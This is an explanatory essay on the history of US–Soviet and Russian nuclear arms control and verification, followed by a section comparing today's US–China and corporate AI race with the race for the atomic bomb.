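For the first fifteen years, treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly redirected the arms race. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding missile launchers, and then both put more warheads on each missile. Deep cuts began only with a 1987 treaty, under which Moscow let American inspectors into its missile bases and up to the gates of a missile factory. The largest cuts came as the Cold War ended. Since 5 February 2026, no treaty has capped the American and Russian arsenals.

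### Fewer launchers, more warheads

The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, in November 1969. Strategic weapons have the range to strike the other side's homeland. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and a five-year agreement, usually called SALT I, limited the missiles themselves.

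The two forces were hard to compare. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles and was adding about 200 a year. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967 but led in bombers and warheads, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The negotiators therefore froze missile launchers at roughly the number each side had. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the limits at 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and 710 submarine launch tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and 950 tubes for the Soviet Union. Each side had to scrap older launchers if it wanted to add submarine tubes up to its limit. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads.

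Warheads were the bigger omission, because the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Such a missile carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases them one by one towards separate targets. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, date the first such missile on alert to August 1970. By July 1975 the United States had 550 of them in silos, which could carry up to three warheads each, or 1,650 in total. The navy eventually put Poseidon missiles, which carried about nine warheads each on average, on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each. Under SALT I these counted as 496 launchers, but they held nearly 4,500 warheads.

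The Soviet Union followed a few years later. Norris and Cochran estimated that it had 2,550 strategic warheads at the end of 1972, 7,488 in 1980 and 11,540 in 1989. They assumed that most missiles carried a full load, so their figures are probably somewhat high. The Pentagon's lower figures also show rapid growth, from 5,000 Soviet warheads in January 1979 to 7,000 two years later, while the American total stayed at about 9,000.

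None of this violated SALT I. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, writes of a "MIRV-Mistake". The mistake made a crisis more dangerous. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. But a missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos with two warheads each, so whoever fires first might destroy more missiles than they use.

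Both governments had proposed banning MIRVs in 1970, each on terms that suited itself. The United States had already tested its own and wanted a ban on further tests, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union wanted to stay free to test because it had not yet done so. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

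Under SALT I, the Soviet Union stopped digging new silos. How much the agreement achieved depends on what Moscow would have done without it. It might have gone on adding 200 missiles a year, but it might also have stopped anyway, because putting more warheads on existing missiles was cheaper than building new silos.

A second agreement, SALT II, would have capped missiles with MIRVs. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Even so, *SALT Treaties* notes that both sides formally observed its main limits until 1986. In 1985, the United States retired a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, to stay within them.

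### Counting from space

The Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors, so the 1972 agreements relied on "national technical means of verification". This was a deliberately vague diplomatic term for the satellites, radars and listening posts that each country operated itself. The United States did not officially admit that it had photographic satellites until 1978.

Analysts could count silos in satellite photographs because a silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig and cannot move. They compared photographs of the same place taken weeks apart to follow the excavation, concrete work and new roads. They could count missile submarines in much the same way, since only a few shipyards built them. During test flights, radars tracked the missile and antennas picked up its telemetry, the radio signals that carry data on its performance. Analysts could often use the tracking data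 and telemetry to work out how many warheads a new missile could release.

No satellite could count the warheads under the nose cone of a missile in its silo. This is a large part of why SALT I did not limit warheads, as the 1963 test ban had not covered underground tests.

The agreements also made the satellites more useful. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other "national technical means" of monitoring, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The two sides also set up a joint commission where they could raise suspicions in private.

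Satellite monitoring could catch a large violation. In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help to guide defensive missiles. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. Detection was quick, but Moscow took six years to agree to dismantle the radar, and by then the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted better relations.

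### Why they limited defences

The ABM Treaty restricted weapons meant only to protect people and missiles from attack, because one country's defenses can make its rival less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma. If one country can shoot down half of the missiles fired at it, its rival needs twice as many to be sure of retaliating, and will probably build them. The rival may also fear that the defended country could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles the rival had left.

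The treaty at first allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to 100 at one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States, which had once planned twelve sites, finished one in North Dakota and closed it within months because it cost too much for the little protection it gave.

This makes the ABM Treaty look like the more successful of the two agreements of 1972, because it stopped a competition that had barely begun. But both sides gave up little by signing it, because interceptors of the time worked poorly and an attacker could overwhelm them with MIRVs.

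### The missiles that both sides destroyed

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe from Soviet territory. It travelled on a truck, so its crews could hide it and move it quickly. In 1979 NATO offered talks and announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Europe from December 1983. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely. Soviet negotiators rejected the proposal and walked out of the talks two years later, as the American missiles arrived.

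The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes how the Soviet position then changed. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in principle. In July 1987 he agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, and on 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington.

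The INF Treaty banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty let both sides remove the nuclear warheads first and reuse them.

To verify the INF Treaty, Washington and Moscow first exchanged lists giving the number and location of every missile, launcher and base it covered. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and came back to confirm that the bases had closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. By June 1994 American inspectors had made more than 450 visits of these kinds, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

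The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside a plant in the other's country for 13 years. The Americans lived outside the plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, which had assembled the SS-20 and still made a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of that missile looked very much like a stage of the SS-20, so satellite images could not have shown whether the plant was secretly making both. The inspectors therefore checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The Soviet inspectors lived outside a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes lasting friendships at Votkinsk, and marriages between American inspectors and Soviet interpreters.

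A complete ban made verification easier because a single missile was enough to prove a violation. With a ceiling of 100 missiles, an inspector who found one would still have to establish that the total exceeded 100. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted the same advantage in 1946, when they proposed making any national uranium mine illegal.

### Why inspections became acceptable

Soviet governments had refused foreign inspectors since 1946, partly to hide how weak the country was. Inspectors would still have learned things in the 1980s, but that reason for refusing them had faded. The Soviet Union had reached rough equality with the United States in strategic weapons in the mid-1970s, and satellites had already photographed most of its large installations.

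The weapons had also changed. A satellite can count silos but may miss a missile on a truck, so the mobile SS-20 gave the Americans a stronger reason to insist on inspections. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race and thought secrecy was harming his own country. His views were probably the decisive change, because nuclear equality and spy satellites had existed for a decade before him and no earlier Soviet leader had drawn the same conclusion.

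The United States was also unwilling to accept unlimited inspection. It had long demanded the right to inspect any suspicious place in the Soviet Union at short notice. When Moscow became willing to agree in 1987, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same right to enter American defence companies and intelligence sites, so they withdrew the demand and settled for inspections of listed sites. For forty years, the United States had not had to decide how much inspection it would accept, because the Soviet Union had refused.

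Some people give part of the credit for the INF Treaty to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that about 100 million Americans watched on 20 November 1983. Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He is said to have sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth. The film can hardly have given Reagan the idea of eliminating the missiles, since he had proposed it two years earlier. It also did not change his policy at the time, as the American missiles went to Europe on schedule that month.

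### Ceilings on warheads

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, on 31 July 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which meant large cuts for both. The Soviet Union broke up five months later with strategic weapons in four of its republics, so START I did not come into force until December 1994. Both sides met the limits by the December 2001 deadline.

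START I counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads. If a type counted as having ten, 50 of those missiles used up 500 of the 6,000 warheads allowed. Inspectors could check this number by choosing a missile at a base. The crew removed the nose cone and covered the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without learning anything about their design. The treaty allowed up to 28 inspections a year, and the parties also exchanged telemetry from their missile tests.

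The rules for bombers were much looser. A bomber without cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although Norris and Cochran estimate that an American bomber on alert carried about 22 nuclear weapons. The real number of warheads could therefore be well above 6,000.

START I expired in December 2009. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in April 2010. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires* gives its ceilings as 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Each bomber still counted as one warhead.

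New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side had to notify the other when one moved between bases or left service. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. This checked only a sample, but the hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false declaration risked exposure.

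By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. These gave each government information that satellites could not supply and that it would otherwise have had to guess.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspections. Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries signed the convention in April 1972. It bars them from developing, making or keeping germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful purpose. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

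The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The negotiators had some reason to leave inspections out, since a fermentation tank that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, and satellite images reveal little about what is inside a small laboratory. They also thought biological weapons had little military value, so few governments would bother to cheat.

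The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of a secret weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it or get inside the plant.

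The West learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. By then the Soviet Union had violated the convention for nearly two decades.

The lack of inspections also harmed Soviet trust in the Americans. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed that the Americans were running a secret programme too until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found that they had been idle for years. Nixon's decision had been genuine, but Moscow could not confirm it, and the supposed American programme gave Soviet scientists a reason to continue their own.

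Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. After six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch determined cheats but might expose secrets of drug companies and its own defensive research. The first objection has some merit, because a biological weapons programme is much easier to hide than a missile. But inspections might still have helped, since the Soviet programme filled dozens of large institutes and factories.

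### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 so that it could build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled several new strategic weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a reply to American defences. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the ABM Treaty's negotiators had wanted to prevent this kind of reaction.

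Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 and had no inspections of its own. New START replaced it in 2011.

The INF Treaty broke down over a missile that inspectors never had a chance to look for, because their right to inspect had ended in 2001, as planned. The ban itself had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained about American launchers in Romania. The dispute was still unresolved when the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned kind. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

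Inspections under New START ended years before its limits did. The two sides stopped visiting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay under the ceilings. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

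New START expired on 5 February 2026. In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Liang (2026) reports that Trump promised a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" the same day. American officials wanted it to cover China's growing arsenal and all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START had left out. China refused to join talks at that stage and said the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did.

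Nothing binding had replaced the treaty by December 2026. On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with the United States alone or with China as well, as Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026) reports.

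In a small sign of movement, Xi's published statement omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000. If his account is accurate, China has not dropped the condition.

In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the summit a missed opportunity. He proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate, much as Robert Kennedy proposed for the two superpowers in 1965. A freeze would suit Washington and Moscow better than Beijing, because it would hold China to a much smaller arsenal than theirs.

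### Treaties or the end of the Cold War?

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in 1986. In January 2026 it was 12,187, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The total fell by more than four-fifths, almost entirely in the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals.

Treaties cannot directly account for most of the fall in warhead numbers after 1986, because none of them limited the total number of warheads. They covered missiles, launchers, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, so a country could move a warhead from a missile into storage and still comply. The treaties also left out most short-range weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, which made up a large part of the 1986 total.

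The order of events also suggests that politics caused much of the reduction in warheads. By Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet and then Russian strategic force shrank from 11,540 warheads at the end of 1989 to about 8,000 in December 1994, when START I came into force. Some of this was early compliance with the treaty, which Moscow had already signed, but the country was also running out of money.

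The fastest cuts were made without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet weapons. Bush also took 450 long-range missiles off alert, and their crews stood down by the next day. Gorbachev announced similar steps a week later. These promises covered thousands of weapons that no treaty had limited, but neither side could inspect the other. Americans have argued ever since about whether Russia carried out its share.

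The INF Treaty is the best evidence that treaties had an effect of their own. The two leaders signed it nearly two years before the Berlin Wall came down, and their armies finished destroying the missiles before the Soviet Union broke up. Relations had to improve first, but better relations alone would not have let either government confirm that the other's last SS-20 or Pershing missile was gone. New START is weaker evidence. Russia said it was staying under the treaty's ceilings through four years of war in Ukraine, which suggests that it found them useful, but it may have had little wish to exceed them anyway.

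The total number of warheads has almost stopped falling. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest have been retired. The number of usable warheads fell to 9,272 in 2017 and has risen every year since, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Much of the increase is in China, whose arsenal no treaty has capped. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

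### The delays

The superpowers first accepted a limit on their missiles 27 years after the Trinity test, and it took them 42 years to agree to destroy any. The table rounds each delay to the nearest year. The figure for biological weapons is only for comparison, since several governments had worked on them before the atomic bomb existed.

| Treaty | Signed | Years after Trinity | What it achieved | What it left open |
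|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | Ended most tests in the open air and greatly reduced fallout | Underground tests, which increased; France and China stayed out |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 | Committed nearly every other country not to build the bomb, with inspections | No deadline for disarmament; four nuclear-armed states are outside it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 27 | Banned a whole category of weapons | No inspections; the Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades |
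| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 27 | Kept missile defences very small for 30 years | Offensive weapons; the United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I | 1972 | 27 | Froze the number of missile launchers | Warheads per missile, and bombers |
| SALT II | 1979 | 34 | Set ceilings that both sides broadly observed until 1986 | Never came into force; total warheads |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 42 | Destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors on site | Missiles at sea and in the air, and China; ended in 2019 |
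| START I | 1991 | 46 | Cut each side to 6,000 strategic warheads by its counting rules | Stored warheads and short-range weapons; expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | 51 | Helped to end tests by the five recognised nuclear powers; built a worldwide monitoring network | Not in force; very small tests are hard to detect |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 57 | Lowered the ceiling to 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads | No inspections of its own; New START replaced it in 2011 |
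| New START | 2010 | 65 | Lowered the ceiling to 1,550 deployed warheads, with 18 inspections a year | Stored and short-range weapons, and China; expired in 2026 with no successor |

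## How does the AI race compare with the race for the bomb?

There are two AI races. Companies, most of the leading ones American, compete to build and sell the most capable models, and nobody doubts that this race is real. The United States and China also compete, but people disagree about what they are competing for and how hard China is trying. American politicians often say that the two countries are sprinting to superintelligence, with China close behind. At the end of 2026, Chinese models are less than a year behind American ones, but China has far less compute, and there is little public evidence that its government is sprinting to superintelligence.

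### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an early and much-discussed case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought that AI might soon take over AI research and improve very quickly, and that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make dictatorship permanent. He therefore wanted the United States to compete fiercely with China. He argued that with "a healthy lead", it could give up part of its advantage to do extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

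Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that much has to go right for this plan to work. China must not attack while the United States pulls ahead. The United States must then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it without unbearable losses. It must also want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The history of the 1940s also gives reason for doubt, because the United States had a four-year monopoly on the bomb and still could not get Stalin to accept international control.

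In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program". It wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, rather than set up the secret government laboratory that the name suggests. It also wanted the Pentagon to give those companies' supplies top priority.

Officials soon took up the comparison. Energy secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge, where the wartime project enriched uranium. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by Wright's department: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

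In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House linked directly to the Manhattan Project, according to a Caixin column by the historian Adam Tooze. The Department of Energy runs the mission, which aims to speed up research with AI by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. It is a large scientific programme but not a government project to build superintelligence, so its aim differs from that of the "Manhattan Project" for AI that Aschenbrenner and the commission discussed.

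The United States has also tried to slow China down. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The nearest equivalent in the 1940s was Groves's secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. American chip policy has been less consistent. The government has loosened the controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as evidence that the United States has not always behaved like a country in a race. A government that believed the first to reach superintelligence would rule the world would be very unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help build it.

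### The race between companies

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. The companies also release new models quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

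They also spend far more than the Manhattan Project did. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is many times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, even after adjusting for inflation, although much of the computing will serve customers.

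Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that the comparison with the 1940s fails mainly because of money. He writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" are driving today's dangerous technologies. He cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might, which gives investors and politicians a reason unrelated to China to keep going. Byrnes worried in 1945 about explaining two billion dollars of spending to Congress, whereas an American president who stopped AI development would have to explain losses to millions of people with savings in shares.

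Competition has already changed at least one company's promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers didn't. It argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

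Critics were not persuaded. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). Anthropic's argument follows the logic of the race for the bomb, with other companies in Germany's place. It works only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and its presence at the front does not make them hurry more.

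AI companies have good evidence about one another's work. In 1942 Arthur Compton had to guess what German physicists were doing. An AI company can test a competitor's new model within hours of its release, though it cannot see what the competitor has not released.

Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases, one person's decision can affect millions of others. A launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a dangerous model would do its harm later, when people misused it. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful where it draws attention to this concentration of power, and argues that the US government needs time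 to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, used Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to explore why people who think superintelligence could be catastrophic go on building it. He found the bomb scientists' reasons "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now, and concluded that if superintelligence is possible, people will almost certainly build it. But his evidence comes from the project that succeeded. Germany also had capable physicists who knew that a bomb was possible, and they never built one.

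### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The argument for racing holds only if a rival is trying to win and is close enough to do so. The Allies believed this about Germany for too long because they had made little effort to check, so the same belief about China is worth testing.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They find no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to beat the United States. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and stand to gain from looser regulation.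 Interest groups in a similar position have exaggerated foreign threats before.

Others see a race already under way. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on rising and declining powers, expects AI to be at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", and says that the United States can win. Some evidence from China also supports the view that there is a race. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence as a sign against their own view.

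The two sides are partly talking about different things. China's government wants to lead in AI as an industry and a military tool, and some Chinese companies say they are aiming for superintelligence. Neither fact shows that China has a national crash programme like the one Roosevelt approved. Aschenbrenner and the commission treated China as a competitor for superintelligence itself, but there is little public evidence for that claim.

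China might have a secret programme, and ruling one out is no easier now than ruling out a German one was for Groves in 1944. The British judged the German programme partly by its lack of huge factories. A similar test could be applied to China, because a sprint to superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph. But the test would be weaker, because a data centre that trains a superintelligence looks much like one that runs a shopping site.

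Chinese companies are not far behind in the models themselves. Their models may fall as much as nine months behind the competition, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). In *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the commentator Michael Parekh gives a similar figure, up from an earlier American lead of three to six months, and attributes the growth to new restrictions in November 2026. Chinese companies had been smuggling in Nvidia chips, renting others in data centres just outside China, and using distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. That month Washington and the American companies moved against all three practices. These estimates are rough because the size of the lead depends on which abilities one measures. Chinese companies may also find ways round the new restrictions.

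The gap in compute is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing there. But its chips do less computation per unit of electricity than Nvidia's, so the site has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

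One site could be misleading, but Huawei's total production also suggests that China is behind in compute. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. They find that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit its most important ways of growing. The comparison somewhat understates China's position, since Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

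China's main advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that building power plants on a vast scale could help China narrow the gap, while American data centres struggle to get enough power. Cheap electricity makes up for some of the inefficiency of Huawei's chips, but it does not help a company that cannot get enough chips.

China is a much more serious competitor than Germany was. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, while Chinese companies sell models that are months behind the best in the world. The Soviet Union after 1945 is a better comparison. Like China, it learned quickly from its rival and had to build its own industry, but it took four years to catch up. A rival this close makes the fear of falling behind more reasonable than it was in 1944. It also leaves the United States with a much smaller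 lead to give up for safety.

China's aims may also change in response to what Americans do. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if American officials keep saying that it is. This danger did not exist with Germany, which knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, whereas Beijing can read American speeches about winning the AI race.

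### What scholars do with the comparison

Some scholars in Hatz's review borrow the vocabulary of nuclear history. Deterrence theorists described a balance in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. One proposal adapts this to AI by having each country deter the other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Other scholars look for mistakes to avoid, such as asking a rival to accept a permanent disadvantage. A few use the 1940s to show that radical ideas can be taken seriously. If the American government once proposed a world monopoly on uranium mining, it is at least not absurd to propose an international monopoly on the most dangerous AI work.

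The history of failures is probably the most useful of these to a government today. *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux et al., 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty to draw a lesson for AI. According to Hatz's summary, it concludes that an AI agreement similar to the treaty is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like and see that restraint benefits them all. The superpowers reached that view of nuclear weapons only after years of crises.

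According to another RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), the usefulness of nuclear precedents depends on what AI turns out to be like. The study suggests an international system like the nuclear one if AI poses grave risks, needs large resources, and relies on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, rules like those for genetic engineering would fit better. If the risks are small, the loose arrangements that govern the internet may be enough. This is a sensible way to use history because it helps governments see what they need to find out about AI before choosing a precedent to follow.

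Critics worry that the comparison harms people's judgement. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (about 2019), Martin and Halina objected that it uses the prestige of a famous success to justify unlimited spending. They preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later had to regulate. Tooze thinks historical analogies are too comforting, because we know that the world survived the nuclear arms race. Both are fair criticisms of politicians who want to rally support, but they apply less to historians who study how the 1940s went wrong.

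Martin and Halina also argued that the Manhattan Project could succeed quickly because physicists had already worked out the basic science, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence, so a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment. Since then, companies have used huge amounts of compute and data to produce very capable models without first settling those principles. Martin and Halina's claim that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's budget is also out of date. They accepted only one similarity, that technical specialists may create a technology without having much say in how others use it, and this has held up better.

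Some of the disagreement is about whether domestic or international governance should come first. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), two specialists in nuclear policy argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. Nuclear history only partly supports this view, because the secrecy rules in a US domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, made an international agreement harder to reach.

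### Feature by feature

The table compares the bomb of the 1940s with advanced AI at the end of 2026. Its final column gives the main effect of each difference on the case for racing and the case for a treaty. Several differences affect both.

| Feature | The bomb | Advanced AI | Effect on the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | A government programme | Private companies, with government support | Weakens the case for a treaty, because governments must also bind companies |
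| Physical ingredient | Fissile material, with few other uses | Advanced chips, with countless other uses | Makes a treaty possible but harder than for uranium |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the file can copy a finished model | Weakens both |
| Sign of success | One unmistakable explosion | Gradual progress and no agreed test | Weakens both |
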